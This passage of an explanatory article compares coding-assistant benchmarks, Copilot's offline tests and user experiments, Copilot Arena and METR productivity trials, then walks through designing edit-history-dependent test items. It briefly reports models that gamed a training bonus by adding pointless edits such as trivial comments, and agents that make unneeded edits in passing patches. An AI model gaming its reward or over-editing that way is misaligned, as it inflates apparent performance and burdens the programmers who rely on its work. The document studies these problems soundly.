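*DevBench* also measures textual similarity to a reference answer and has an LLM judge rate relevance and helpfulness, with a combined score out of 10. The judge gave Mistral 9.22 and GPT-5.5 only 6.11, although GPT-5.5 passed the tests far more often. Plausible code can fail because of one wrong condition. In one JavaScript task, a function had to distinguish an empty list from an empty object, and DeepSeek's version usually failed because it used "and" where the check needed "or".

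Mistral's similarity score on the 300 C# tasks is exactly zero, which suggests that its answers were missing or unreadable. If the judge had also given those answers zero, Mistral's average judge score across six languages couldn't have exceeded 8.33, but it did. Either the average leaves out the C# answers or the judge approved of answers that had nothing in common with the reference.

Writing new code protects users' privacy, and until Microsoft published the 1,800 tasks, no model could have trained on them. But it also makes the tasks less realistic. They average 57.6 lines, including the answer, and the benchmark's developers kept only categories whose tasks a model can solve from the code before and after the cursor. This excludes any difficulty that comes from edit history, another file or an unstated change of plan. EDIT-Bench lost similar cases when its annotators dropped ambiguous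 requests. Microsoft's benchmark also favours difficult completions and weights every category equally, so GPT-5.5's score of 43.5% doesn't estimate how often its completions would be right in daily use.

### CursorBench: real sessions behind closed doors

Cursor takes CursorBench's tasks from its own engineers' coding sessions. According to its *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026), the typical request has 390 characters, compared with 1,185 to 3,055 in the public benchmarks it examined, and the typical solution changes 181 lines, compared with 7 to 10. Cursor keeps the tasks private, so models are unlikely to have trained on them.

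In one task, an engineer reports that a program ended with an error even though its second and third attempts succeeded. The engineer links to the code and logs and asks the agent to find the bug. The code looks correct, and the logs contain unrelated warnings. The cause is a bug in a tool that converts the code before it runs. This bug leaves the first error in memory during later attempts. Anthropic's *Working at the frontier* describes two more tasks. One consists of an error report and the word "fix". In the other, the user blames the wrong part of the program, to test whether the model questions the user's explanation.

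In March 2026, GPT-5.4 scored 63.9% and Kimi K2.5 36.0%, a gap of 28 points. On SWE-bench Multilingual, a public set of bug reports, the gap was 12 points. Cursor has separate tests of related behaviour, including one where the user asks a question and the agent should not change the code.

Cursor updates the tasks as its engineers' work changes, so scores from different versions aren't comparable. Claude Fable 5 scored 72.9% on an earlier version, while the newer Fable 5.2 scores 61.3% on version 4.1, probably because version 4.0 introduced longer tasks. Gemini 4 Neon leads Cursor's version 4.1 leaderboard with 65.4% at its highest effort setting but scores 45.5% at its lowest, so the effort setting can matter as much as the choice of model.

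Nobody outside Cursor can check these results. Epoch AI lists them but takes them from Cursor's leaderboard. Cursor also sells a model, Composer, that it trains to work in the same environment as the benchmark. Cursor's engineers may not be typical of its customers.

CursorBench has an advantage over ProCodeBench because developers wrote its requests themselves before the work was done. Each task supplies current code (C) and an instruction (U). In the product, Composer also receives information about recent files and the user's earlier messages, but Cursor's description of the benchmark mentions only the code and the initial request. The engineer who typed "fix" knew which lines they had just changed, but the model may have to find those lines without a record of the edits.

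## Evidence from deployed assistants: do benchmark scores predict what users accept?

A benchmark helps the maker of an editor choose a model only if higher-scoring models also serve programmers better. Checking this requires several models, test scores for each, and enough users to compare the results. Microsoft had all three while developing the current model for GitHub Copilot's inline suggestions, and its November 2026 report compares 20 candidate models. Their test scores did not predict well how much suggested code users kept. One test, which used records of what earlier users had accepted and rejected, gave some indication of how often users would dismiss suggestions.

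### One model in place of three

Copilot used to have separate models for completion, nearby edits and distant edits. The editor called them in a fixed order, sometimes making four calls for one suggestion, and always tried completion first. In one of Microsoft's examples, a programmer writing a program about feeding penguins has typed `Fa` as the name of a new class. The completion model can only add to this, and suggests `FastingPenguin`. The unified model can also change existing text, and it replaces `Fa` with `Fish`.

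Microsoft merged the models in two phases. Phase 1 combined the models for nearby and distant edits. Phase 2 added completion, which accounts for more than 70% of the occasions when a suggestion could be made.

A second example shows how the edit history can help. The programmer has deleted `fish`, the name of a parameter in the function `feed_penguin`, and typed `fo`. The history contains the old name, and the input also includes a call to the function from a recently viewed file. The model completes the new name as `food`, then makes the matching changes on two later lines and in the other file. The prompt also includes an instruction to avoid undoing the programmer's last change unless it contains an obvious error.

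Microsoft reports no experiment that removes the edit history, so its results can't show how much the history contributes.

### Five tests before release

The first of the five offline tests, which need no live users, is Simulation Tests. It replays recorded editing sessions and prompts the model for a suggestion. Each case is labeled MustHave (a suggestion is essential), NiceToHave (a suggestion is welcome) or MustAvoid (a particular kind of suggestion would be a mistake). People scored reference suggestions for each case as bad (0), acceptable (0.1) or good (1). A model suggestion that matches a reference gets that reference's score, and an LLM judge scores the rest. The "total" is the sum of the MustHave and NiceToHave scores, while MustAvoid has a separate percentage.

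Augmented HumanEval is based on the HumanEval infilling tests and uses the same three kinds of gap.

The Output View Kind test records how the editor would display each suggestion, for example as ghost text or as a replacement beside the old code, and how often the model suggests nothing. It does not grade the suggestions. On this test, the final phase 1 model made no suggestion in 55% of cases.

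Pseudo-Online Evaluation (POE) comes closest to using real users' reactions. It draws equal numbers of cases from moments when a user accepted an earlier model's suggestion, moments when a user rejected one, and moments with no edit. An LLM judge sees the new model's suggestion together with the earlier one and its outcome, and estimates whether the user would accept or reject the new one. Microsoft then divides the acceptance rate by the rejection rate.

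POE also measures abstention by comparing how often a model makes no suggestion when the user rejected the earlier suggestion with how often it makes none when the user accepted it. A model that abstains in 45% of the rejected cases and 20% of the accepted ones scores 2.25. The final phase 1 model scored 2.23. The weakness of POE is that users reacted to a different suggestion from the one being judged. Someone who rejected `round(total)` because it dropped the cents might have accepted `round(total, 2)`, so the judge has to guess how the user would have reacted to the new suggestion.

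The smallest test, Qualitative Must-Haves (QMH), has 19 cases based on failures that Microsoft's staff noticed. In one typical failure, a programmer adds a `password` field after `email` in one part of a form, and the model repeats the addition elsewhere but puts `password` before `email`. An LLM judge passes or fails each answer.

Microsoft used the tests as a series of filters. It saved a version of the model every 100 training steps and ran QMH on each one. The best versions went on to the other four tests, then to staff who used them in the editor, and finally to a sample of the public.

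### Experiments on users

For each online experiment, Microsoft randomly selected a small fraction of VS Code users and divided them equally between the existing system and the candidate. Most ran for at least a week, and the shortest ran for five days. Because the assignment was random, the groups should differ only by chance, apart from the model or interface under test.

The main measures are per-user averages of suggestions accepted, dismissed (explicitly rejected) and ignored, and of characters retained after 30 seconds and five minutes. Microsoft counts at most 35,000 retained characters per user, which limits the influence of very heavy users.

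These measures are amounts, so a model can raise several of them by making more suggestions. More acceptances may come with more interruptions, and longer suggestions can increase retained characters even if users keep the same share of what they accept. Microsoft therefore judged each candidate on all the measures together.

The experiments were also less precise than their size might suggest. For the final phase 1 model, dismissals rose by 16%, with a margin of error of 19 percentage points. This isn't statistically significant, but the interval runs from a 3% fall to a 35% rise. Microsoft notes that a result like this can't establish that two systems are equivalent.

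In an early round of phase 1, two candidates met the targets on the offline tests and the online measures, but staff who used them still found too many suggestions, misplaced insertions and duplicated code. Microsoft created QMH in response and made POE its main offline test.

The start of phase 2 shows that a model can score well on a completion benchmark and still do worse with users. The phase 1 model had scored 92.0% on the single-line gaps of Augmented HumanEval, 75.9% on the multi-line gaps and 84.2% on the random spans. When Microsoft tried using it for all suggestions, without the separate completion model, accepted suggestions fell by 22% and characters retained after 30 seconds fell by 19%.

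Microsoft suspected that some suggestions were too short, so users accepted a promising start and later rewrote it. HumanEval fill-in-the-gap tests wouldn't show this well, because the code after the gap indicates where the model has to stop. At a real cursor, the model often has no such cue for how much to write. But the report gives no HumanEval scores for the old completion model, which may have been better both on HumanEval and in real use.

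### How test scores compared with user behaviour

Microsoft ran 24 candidates in online experiments and stopped four early, mostly after clear signs of harm. For the other 20, it calculated rank correlations between offline scores and online results. If d is the difference between a model's two ranks and n is the number of models, then without ties

ρ = 1 − 6Σd² / (n(n² − 1))

Spearman's ρ is 1 if both measures rank the models in the same order, −1 if the orders are opposite, and near 0 if they are unrelated. If two rankings of ten models differ only in that the first and second models are swapped, the third and fourth are swapped, and so on, the sum of the squared rank differences (Σd²) is 10 and ρ is 0.94.

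The online results are changes relative to the system in use at the time. That system differed between phases, so Microsoft calculated the correlations separately for each phase, with 8 to 10 experiments in each.

| Offline measure | Online measure | Phase 1 | Phase 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulation Tests, total | Shown suggestions | 0.52 | 0.65 |
| | Accepted suggestions | 0.25 | 0.05 |
| | Dismissed suggestions | 0.84 | 0.60 |
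| | Ignored suggestions | 0.45 | 0.60 |
| Augmented HumanEval, multi-line | Retained characters, 30 seconds | 0.07 | 0.30 |
| | Retained characters, 5 minutes | 0.22 | 0.36 |
| Output View Kind, number of no-edit responses | Retained characters, 30 seconds | 0.24 | −0.31 |
| | Retained characters, 5 minutes | 0.28 | −0.19 |
| POE, rejection rate | Dismissed suggestions | 0.38 | 0.62 |
| POE, acceptance-to-rejection ratio | Dismissed suggestions | −0.71 | −0.45 |
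| | Retained characters, 30 seconds | 0.06 | −0.55 |
| | Retained characters, 5 minutes | 0.10 | −0.24 |
| QMH, cases passed | Retained characters, 30 seconds | – | 0.13 |
| | Retained characters, 5 minutes | – | 0.06 |

Models with higher totals on Simulation Tests had more suggestions dismissed, but hardly more accepted. The scoring rule may explain this. If two models make equally good suggestions, but one makes them in 60 cases and the other in 70, the second gets a total about a sixth higher, and the scoring has no penalty for suggestions made at the wrong moment. The test may therefore have partly measured how often a model makes suggestions, which also fits the correlation between totals and suggestions shown.

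Augmented HumanEval scores were only weakly related to the code users kept. The relationship between the number of no-edit responses and the code users kept changed direction between the phases, so giving no edit more often was not clearly good or bad.

POE did best. In both phases, models with a higher acceptance-to-rejection ratio had fewer dismissals, but they didn't leave more code behind, and in phase 2 they tended to leave less. A cautious model could produce this pattern, since it would annoy users less often and write less for them.

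None of these correlations is significant after correction for the number of comparisons. With ten experiments, a single rank correlation reaches the usual 5% significance level at about 0.65 in either direction, and only the 0.84 and the −0.71 are clearly stronger than that. Microsoft examined more than 30 correlations, so one or two could reach that level by chance. The 95% confidence interval for the correlation between the POE ratio and dismissals runs from −0.95 to −0.09 in phase 1 and from −0.92 to 0.34 in phase 2.

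The tests may still be useful despite the low correlations, because the candidates had already passed the filters, and a test that is good at rejecting bad models may be unable to rank the rest. The nine phase 2 candidates with QMH scores all fell within a narrow range, so one or two cases could decide their order. The online results also vary a lot by chance, which would lower the correlation even for a perfect test.

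POE, by contrast, may look better than it is. Microsoft used the same POE examples to adjust the LLM judge that graded the models during training, so the models learned from a judge already adjusted to the test.

The tests did help expose one training mistake. Microsoft had given models a bonus for suggesting several edits at once, and some learned to add pointless changes such as trivial comments. The median POE acceptance rate was 30.7% for nine models trained with the bonus and 34.4% for nine trained without it. The two groups also differed in other ways, but Microsoft dropped the bonus.

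### The same model with a different interface

The final phase 2 model handles completion, nearby edits and distant edits. Microsoft tested it twice against the phase 1 model paired with the old completion model. In one experiment only the model changed, and in the other the editor's handling of suggestions changed as well. The figures are percentage changes per user with 95% margins of error.

| Measure | New model only | New model and adapted editor |
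|---|---|---|
| Accepted suggestions | +2.9 ± 7.5 | +4.4 ± 7.4 |
| Dismissed suggestions | +12.2 ± 12.2 | −10.1 ± 9.9 |
| Ignored suggestions | +9.3 ± 6.9 | +5.6 ± 6.1 |
| Retained characters, 30 seconds | −13.3 ± 7.5 | −3.3 ± 5.7 |
| Retained characters, 5 minutes | −11.6 ± 7.8 | −2.4 ± 6.0 |

With the editor unchanged, the new model looked worse than the previous system, even though it had scored higher than the phase 1 model on all three parts of Augmented HumanEval, including 82.3% compared with 75.9% on the multi-line gaps. That offline comparison left out the separate completion model that was part of the previous system.

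Much of the difference in dismissals comes from an editor change that stopped ignored ghost text from reappearing as a next-edit suggestion. When Microsoft tested this change alone, dismissals fell by 22.40% and ignored suggestions by 5.77%, while accepted suggestions and retained characters didn't change significantly. Suggestions took about 4% longer to appear.

The same group of users had the complete new system in this test and in the comparison with the old one, so the two results can be combined:

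(1 − 0.1006) / (1 − 0.2240) ≈ 1.16

The new system had 10% fewer dismissals than the old one, but without this one change it would have had about 16% more. The model's edits were equally good in both cases.

How soon suggestions appeared also affected acceptance. The editor can show the first part of a suggestion while the rest is still arriving, and turning this off reduced the number of accepted suggestions by 10%. An older technical setting that made suggestions take 11% longer to appear reduced the number of accepted suggestions by 8%. An offline test that grades only the text of an edit would miss both effects.

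The 22.40% fall is well established, but the 10% improvement over the old system is less certain. Its p-value is 0.045, which isn't significant after correcting for the 12 measures in the experiment. Microsoft also chose the model partly because of these results, which tends to make the chosen model look better than it is.

Microsoft surveyed about 200 of its most active internal users after a week with the new system. Of the 25 who replied, three thought the suggestions had improved and 22 noticed no difference. One respondent complained of suggestions that restored text they had just deleted. The deletion should have been in the edit history, so supplying the history doesn't guarantee that a model will use it well.

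### Copilot Arena: choosing between two completions

*Copilot Arena* (Chi, Chen and colleagues, 2025) let users compare two models on the same code, whereas Microsoft's experiments gave each user one system at a time. Its VS Code extension showed two completions, one above the other, in random order. Users could keep typing or accept either completion with a keyboard shortcut, which counted as a vote for the model that generated it. Over three months, 1,642 users cast 11,604 votes on ten models.

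The votes determine a strength β for each model, chosen so that the probability of model i beating model j is

p = e^βᵢ / (e^βᵢ + e^βⱼ)

If one model's strength is 0.4 higher than another's, users should prefer the stronger model about 60% of the time. DeepSeek Coder and Claude 3.5 Sonnet came first. These models are now old, but comparing this ranking with others is still informative.

Chi and colleagues compared their ranking with those of three fixed benchmarks, LiveBench, LiveCodeBench and BigCodeBench, and found rank correlations between −0.15 and 0.10. The correlation with the coding section of Chatbot Arena, which also relies on users' votes, was 0.62. Smaller models such as GPT-4o mini and Qwen2.5-Coder 32B tended to do better on the fixed benchmarks than with users.

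The users' work differed from the benchmarks. Only 18% of it involved designing algorithms, and the typical input had 1,600 characters, four times as many as a HumanEval problem. When Chi and colleagues compared votes on website and server code with votes on algorithms, 28 of 90 win rates differed by more than 16.6 percentage points. Only 6 differed by that much when they compared Python with other languages. Adding programming languages to a benchmark without changing the kind of exercise may therefore do little to make it more realistic.

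However, the correlations are imprecise because there are so few models. A correlation of 0.10 across all ten models would have a 95% confidence interval from about −0.57 to 0.69, and some comparisons had as few as eight models. So the fixed benchmarks might still predict users' preferences moderately well.

The votes also cover a small part of what users saw. Copilot Arena supplied over 4.5 million suggestions. Even if that figure counts the two completions in a pair separately, users voted on at most about one pair in 190. They accepted neither completion in the other pairs, so the ranking reflects which model users preferred when at least one completion was good enough. The extension also waited for the slower model, typically for about one second, and users were less likely to vote when the delay was longer.

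As in Microsoft's experiments, the software around the model made a large difference. Chat models often failed to fill gaps because they repeated existing code or used the wrong format. Chi and colleagues told the models to repeat a little of the surrounding code, then removed the repetition automatically. On HumanEval's random-span gaps, this raised Claude 3.5 Sonnet's score from 56.1% to 73.0% and Llama 3.1 70B's from 7.4% to 49%. The models received the code before and after the cursor but no edit history, so we can't tell from the votes which model uses past edits best.

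### Whether accepted code saves time

A user may accept a suggestion and then spend longer checking and repairing it than typing the code would have taken. Acceptance counts don't include that time, but a trial that compares how long tasks take with and without AI does. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) reports such a trial, conducted at METR.

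Sixteen developers listed 246 tasks on open-source projects they had worked on for an average of five years. For each task, they predicted how long it would take with AI and without it. The researchers then decided at random whether the developer could use AI. When it was allowed, most developers used the Cursor editor with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet. The measure was

S = (average time with AI allowed / average time without AI) − 1

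with an adjustment for the predicted difficulty of the tasks. The developers had expected AI to reduce their time by 24%, and afterwards they believed it had reduced it by 20%. In fact, tasks took 19% longer with AI.

Their acceptance figures would not have revealed this. They accepted just under 44% of what the AI generated. All said they had to modify AI code, and 56% said they often had to make major changes to it. In the screen recordings, checking and cleaning up AI output took about 9% of their time on tasks where AI was allowed. After the study, 69% kept using Cursor. Microsoft also counts users who accept suggestions on at least two different days, but the trial shows people may keep using a tool that slows them down. Some developers said working with AI took less effort, which could be a good reason to continue.

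Part of the trouble was that the AI lacked information. One developer said that "AI doesn't pick the right location to make the edits". Another knew that an odd-looking line had to stay for compatibility with older data, but had trouble explaining this to the model.

The trial is weaker evidence about inline suggestions than about AI tools in general, because the developers used Cursor's chat or agent on most of the tasks where AI was allowed. They also knew their projects unusually well. Becker and colleagues found that AI slowed them down more on familiar kinds of task, and suggest that it might have sped up people working on new or unfamiliar code.

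The models have improved a great deal since then. *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2026) describes a second experiment, which METR began in August 2025 with ten of the original developers and 47 new ones. The table gives the estimates METR (2026) published in February. A negative figure means that tasks took less time with AI.

| Developers | Change in time with AI | Confidence interval |
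|---|---|---|
| Original trial, early 2025 | +19% | +2% to +39% |
| Ten of the same developers, second experiment | −18% | −38% to +9% |
| 47 new developers, second experiment | −4% | −15% to +9% |

METR considers the newer figures unreliable and thinks they probably underestimate the time saved. Some developers refused to take part because they didn't want to work without AI. Of those who did take part, between 30% and 50% said they had held back tasks they didn't want to do without it. One developer completed none of the tasks for which AI was forbidden. Some also ran several agents at once or worked on something else while an agent was busy, which made their time hard to measure. METR thinks AI probably sped developers up by early 2026, but the experiment can't show by how much.

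Asking developers directly doesn't solve the problem. In a METR (2026) survey of 349 technical workers, the typical respondent reported working three times as fast with AI. Typical estimates of how much AI increased the value of their work ranged from 1.4 to 2 times, depending on the question. METR suspects that many answers were too high, partly because the developers in the original trial had been so wrong about their own speed. METR's own staff, who know about that result, gave the lowest estimates of any group.

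### Faults that appear after five minutes

Retained characters are a better measure than acceptance alone, because they exclude code that users quickly undo. But a fault can easily survive for five minutes. Suppose a programmer wants `total` to round its result to cents, and the assistant suggests this line:

```python
    return round(subtotal * (1 + rate))
```

The line looks right, so the programmer accepts it, but it rounds to whole units of currency because the second argument, `2`, is missing. Five minutes later the code is still there, so all its characters count as retained. The programmer may not learn of the mistake until a colleague reviews the change or a customer receives the wrong bill. The measure can also miss good suggestions, for example when a programmer accepts a correct loop, learns from it how to solve the problem, and replaces it with something shorter.

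Data from companies suggest that AI coding tools create substantial work after the code is written. Chen and Stratton (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, studied 718 firms that adopted these tools at different times, comparing firms that had adopted them with firms that had not yet done so. Both assistants and agents increased coding productivity, but the gains didn't fully carry over into software output. After firms adopted agents, code reviews took longer and contained more comments, and a larger share of code updates needed revision. MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?* similarly reports that developers with AI wrote much more code but didn't release correspondingly more software.

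*Vibe Coding* cites figures from Faros AI, a company that sells software for measuring engineering work. Among 22,000 developers, review time, bugs per developer and incidents per code update all grew several times faster than individual output. These figures are weaker evidence of cause and effect, because teams that adopted AI may also have changed in other ways.

All these data cover AI coding tools in general, including agents that write whole changes, so they don't give an error rate for accepted inline suggestions. Estimating that rate would require following the accepted lines through code review and later bug fixes, and comparing them with lines that programmers typed themselves, which also contain mistakes.

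## How to build a test that requires history, instruction and code together

A task can supply edit history (H), current code (C) and an instruction (U) and still be solvable from only two of them. To test whether an assistant combines all three, a researcher has to write tasks that nobody can solve reliably without all of them, then confirm this by removing one source at a time. The steps below use one such task, from a small shop program, as an example.

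### Step 1: Write code that leaves the instruction open

The file has three functions:

```python
DISCOUNT = 0.10

def order_total(lines):
    total = sum(x["price"] * x["quantity"] for x in lines if not x["cancelled"])
    return round(total * (1 - DISCOUNT), 2)

def refund_total(lines):
    return sum(x["price"] * x["quantity"] for x in lines)

def quote_total(lines):
    return sum(x["price"] * x["quantity"] for x in lines)
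```

`order_total` does three things that `refund_total` doesn't: it skips cancelled lines, applies a discount and rounds to cents. The history shows that the programmer has only just added the rounding:

```diff
-    return total * (1 - DISCOUNT)
+    return round(total * (1 - DISCOUNT), 2)
```

The instruction is "same for refunds".

With only the code and the instruction, "same" could mean any one or more of the three differences, which makes seven possible edits. Copying all three would be a sensible guess. The history shows which edit is intended, because the programmer has just made one change and wants that change repeated.

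`quote_total` makes the instruction necessary. Without it, a next-edit model could round `refund_total` simply because it resembles the function the programmer just edited. When the file includes `quote_total`, the history still shows what the change is, but the programmer might want it in `refund_total`, `quote_total`, both or neither.

### Step 2: Write tests that forbid the wrong edits

The hidden tests have to require the rounding, and they also have to fail an edit that brings the discount along with it. One well-chosen input does both:

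```python
LINES = [
    {"price": 3.333, "quantity": 2, "cancelled": False},
    {"price": 5.00, "quantity": 1, "cancelled": True},
]

def close(result, expected):
    return not isinstance(result, str) and abs(float(result) - expected) < 0.0001

def test_refunds():
    assert close(refund_total(LINES), 11.67)

def test_orders_unchanged():
    assert close(order_total(LINES), 6.00)

def test_quotes_unchanged():
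    assert close(quote_total(LINES), 11.666)
```

Each possible edit to `refund_total` gives a different result on these two lines:

| Change to `refund_total` | Result |
|---|---|
| None | 11.666 |
| Rounding | 11.67 |
| Discount | 10.4994 |
| Skipping cancelled lines | 6.666 |
| Rounding and discount | 10.50 |
| Rounding and skipping | 6.67 |
| Discount and skipping | 5.9994 |
| All three | 6.00 |

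Only the second row passes. The starting file fails, so a model can't pass by returning it unchanged. The `order_total` test fails if a model undoes the programmer's last edit.

The tests don't require a particular method, so a model can call `round`, use Python's `decimal` module, or write a helper that both functions share. The `close` function accepts the results of all of these but rejects text such as "11.67", which would break any code that adds refunds together. The tests call only functions that already exist, so the model doesn't have to guess any names.

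A model could still pass these tests if it rounds each line before adding them up, because 6.67 + 5.00 is also 11.67. A second input with two lines at 1.004 each catches this mistake, because rounding the sum gives 2.01 and rounding each line first gives 2.00.

OpenAI's audit of SWE-bench Verified found many tasks whose tests required more than the description specified. Of the 138 tasks it examined, 35.5% had tests that required one particular implementation, and 18.8% had tests for behaviour that the description never mentioned. In one task from the SymPy mathematics library, the tests checked all three faults that the original change repaired, although the description covered only one.

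A test author can't foresee every unwanted change. In *How Much Do Coding Agents Over-Edit, and Why?*, Goel, Steenhoek and Hu (2026) look for the rest by reverting one block of changed lines at a time in a passing patch and rerunning the tests. A block counts as unneeded if the tests still pass without it. In successful patches from 18 models on SWE-bench Verified, an average of 11% of the code blocks were unneeded. Of the unneeded blocks the researchers examined more closely, 89% changed what the program did.

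The developers' own patches did slightly worse by the same measure, with about 14% of their code unneeded. Much of that code probably had a purpose that the tests missed. When Goel and colleagues added checks of behaviour, the share of all developer code blocks that counted as unneeded fell from 33% to 3%. Benchmark designers should therefore inspect flagged blocks before counting them as unneeded, and compare models' patches with developers' patches for the same change.

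### Step 3: Run every item under four conditions

Each item runs four times with the same code and tests, and only the information given to the model changes. The scores here are invented.

| Condition | What the model gets | Items solved (%) |
|---|---|---|
| C | The file | 20 |
| H, C | The file and the record of the last edit | 35 |
| C, U | The file and "same for refunds" | 40 |
| H, C, U | All of these | 75 |

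APEval has the same four combinations but uses different problems for each, so its columns can't be subtracted from one another. Here they can. History adds 15 points when there is no instruction (20 to 35) and 35 points when there is one (40 to 75). The difference between those two gains is the interaction:

I = s(HCU) − s(HC) − s(CU) + s(C) = 75 − 35 − 40 + 20 = 20

If the two sources helped independently, the full score would be 20 + 15 + 20 = 55. The other 20 points come from having both at once.

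The interaction can be negative. If the instruction were "round refunds to cents", a model might score 90 with the instruction, whether or not it had the history, 60 with the history alone, and 20 with neither. The interaction would then be 90 − 60 − 90 + 20 = −40, because the instruction makes the history redundant. Someone choosing a model for an editor may care more about the 35-point gain in the table, which is how much the history helps when the programmer has already typed a request. The interaction measures only whether the sources work together.

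Two benchmarks measure the effect of missing details by comparing versions of the same task. *AM-Bench* (2026) grades complete and incomplete versions against the same reference. *ClarifyCodeBench* (Fang, Li and colleagues, 2026) runs each programming problem with the full description, with details deleted, with a chance to ask about the deleted details, and with the answers supplied. All six models solved fewer problems when details were missing, and supplying the answers recovered most of the loss. Neither benchmark includes a condition that removes edit history.

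When one source is missing, the best response may be to ask a question or do nothing. The tests count both as failures, so the researcher should record them separately from wrong edits. For example, when a model is given only C and U, the reply "same what?" reflects the problem better than an edit that applies the discount.

### Step 4: Write siblings with different answers

Rounding money is so common that a model could add it without using the history, which would make the item look easier than it is. Test writers can guard against this by reusing the file with different histories. In one variant, the programmer has just added the discount to `order_total`. In another, they have just made it skip cancelled lines. All three items have the same current code and instruction, but the right answer is 11.67 for the original, 10.4994 for the first variant and 6.666 for the second.

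The instruction can vary as well. Changing it to "same for quotes" moves the edit to the other function. Three histories and two instructions make six items from one file, each with its own correct edit. That puts a ceiling on guessing:

- Without the history, three items look the same, so a model can average at most 33%.
- Without the instruction, two items look the same, and the limit is 50%.
- With the code alone, all six look the same, and the limit is about 17%.

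A model that solves every task when it has all three sources, and otherwise guesses as well as possible, has an interaction of 100 − 50 − 33 + 17, or about 33 points. A model that also solves every task with all three sources, but never guesses correctly when any are missing, would have an interaction of 100 points. Because the interaction depends partly on how a model guesses, a report should print all four scores next to it.

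### Step 5: Check the items with people

Whoever writes a test item knows the answer, so they are badly placed to judge whether others can find it. Fang and colleagues had two doctoral students delete details from programming problems and check each other's work. The students checked that each shortened request still sounded natural, that it was ambiguous, and that the deleted details were enough to recover the original intent. This produced 419 problems.

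Each condition of the refund item should go to a different group of programmers, because someone who has just read the history can't forget it when answering without it. For example, five people could get all three sources, five only the instruction and code, and five only the history and code. Each person writes the edit they think the user wants and lists any others that seem equally reasonable. These lists help distinguish ambiguous items, which should produce several plausible readings, from items that people fail only because they are difficult.

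A simple rule is to keep an item if at least four of the five people who see the history, instruction and code pass the tests, and fewer than four pass in every other group. If 90% of programmers could solve the item with all three, at least four out of five would pass 92% of the time. If they were guessing among three equally likely edits, at least four would pass less than 5% of the time. For 200 items, the check takes 3,000 readings, or 150 hours at three minutes each. A researcher could save time by checking the full version of each item first and dropping those that fail.

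EDIT-Bench's annotators dropped requests that were still ambiguous after they had read the code. A test that also requires edit history should keep such requests when the history makes them clear.

Human review won't find every gap. *TestJack* (2026), an audit of coding benchmarks, found unstated requirements even in tasks that authors had written from scratch and reviewed. One task required a display to scroll "only when the widget is already following the end", but never defined that condition. The audit counts a requirement as ambiguous if the task doesn't state it and most of the models that pass the official tests skip it. The same idea works before release. If several strong models all fail the refund item by rounding each line first, the author should recheck whether the history rules that out.

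### Step 6: Add control items

The main items all reward using the history, so a model could score well by always repeating the last edit. The control items, which all start from the refund item, detect this.

| Control | What changes | Right response |
|---|---|---|
| Irrelevant edits added | The history also includes edits from an unrelated file | Round refunds |
| Irrelevant edits only | Unrelated edits of similar length replace the history | Score should match C, U |
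| Misleading edit | An hour earlier, the programmer added the discount to `order_total` | Round refunds |
| Conflict | The instruction is now "give refunds the discount too" | Apply the discount without rounding |
| Nothing to do | `refund_total` already rounds to cents | Leave the code alone |
| Half done | `refund_total` rounds to whole units | Correct it to cents |

The irrelevant edits help separate the effect of the history's content from the effect of a longer prompt. *Lost in the Noise* (2026) found that distracting material easily causes language models to make mistakes. The effect depends on the kind of material, though. *Context Poisoning as Extreme-Value Attention Interference in Long-Context Language Models* (2026) describes a test in which a model had to retrieve a numeric code from a long text. Other codes with different labels did not reduce accuracy. Sentences identical to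 the right one except for the number cut accuracy from 100% to almost zero, and just one such sentence among fifty distractors cut it by about a third.

Finding a number is much simpler than editing code, but the result suggests that a misleading history should closely resemble the true one. The older discount edit meets this requirement because it changes the same line of the same function. The edits need timestamps or a clear order, and the human check must confirm that people still take "same" to mean the latest edit.

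In the conflict item, the instruction should take priority because it is the programmer's most recent and most explicit statement. A model that follows the instruction but also adds the rounding returns 10.50 instead of 10.4994 and fails the test.

The last two rows should be used together because, as Gloaguen and colleagues found with agents, an instruction that stops needless edits can also stop needed ones. They also found that the wording of the prompt affects how often a model correctly leaves repaired code alone. Telling GPT-5.4 mini to edit the code lowered that rate from 60.5% to 36.5%, and telling it to reproduce the bug first, without mentioning that it could leave the code alone, lowered it to 47.5%. More reasoning made no significant difference. Every item's prompt should therefore say that making no change is acceptable, because saying so only in the controls would reveal which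 items they are.

A test for an assistant that makes unprompted suggestions also needs cases without an instruction, such as Microsoft's MustAvoid cases. The control scores should stay out of the main average, because including them could give a cautious model and a reckless one the same average.

### Step 7: Use a judge only for what tests can't check

Unit tests are enough to grade the refund item. Other requests, such as "explain this in a comment" or "use clearer names", have no single behaviour to test, and some projects won't build outside their owner's computer. An LLM judge can grade both cases, but how well it does so depends on the information it has about the programmer's intent.

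Recent results are good when the judge has a written requirement. Farrag repeated an earlier study in which models asked to explain and fix code had rejected an average of 60.7% of the programs labelled correct. Newer models rejected 20.3% under the original scoring, and far fewer after Farrag audited the programs and corrected the labels. Some of the apparent errors came from incorrect labels. The original checking code for one benchmark never ran its tests, and Farrag found 79 faulty programs that had passed even a first audit of the labels.

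The choice of judge still matters. Farrag cites RTLReview-Bench, a test on hardware designs in which 12 current models rejected between 2% and 59% of correct designs, depending on the model.

Judges do far worse when they must guess what the user wanted. In *Comparing Developer and LLM Biases in Code Evaluation*, Mittal, Shar and colleagues (2026) gave 13 judges the pairs of edits that EDIT-Bench's users had chosen between. The best judge picked the edit the user preferred 56% of the time, where chance would give 50%. That figure excludes pairs on which a judge's choice changed when the two edits swapped places. Across the study's three kinds of task, counting those pairs lowered the scores of general-purpose models by 8 to 24 points.

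People found these choices difficult too. The majority vote of a group of annotators matched the user's choice on 20 of 30 edits (66.7%). With so few examples, the true rate could be from about 50% to 80%. The judges in this study date from 2025 or earlier, so newer ones may do better, but the annotators' result suggests that the two edits and the file often don't contain enough information to determine which edit the user chose.

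The lesson for a benchmark is to give the judge the intent in words, since the author of the item knows it. Kikuta (2026), in *Edit Recommendation*, uses a format that suits this. The paper tests whether a model can predict a user's next request for changes to code or a document. A judge splits the real request into separate changes, then marks each one as satisfied, contradicted or absent in the prediction. For the refund item, the list would be:

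- `refund_total` rounds its result to cents.
- `refund_total` applies no discount and still counts cancelled lines.
- `order_total` and `quote_total` behave as before.

Kikuta's judge allows extra details in a prediction if they don't conflict with the request. An editing benchmark needs a stricter rule, so the list includes what must stay the same. Kikuta also ran the judge three times on each case and took the majority verdict. All three runs agreed on 96.3% of cases, which shows that the judge was consistent but not that its verdicts were correct.

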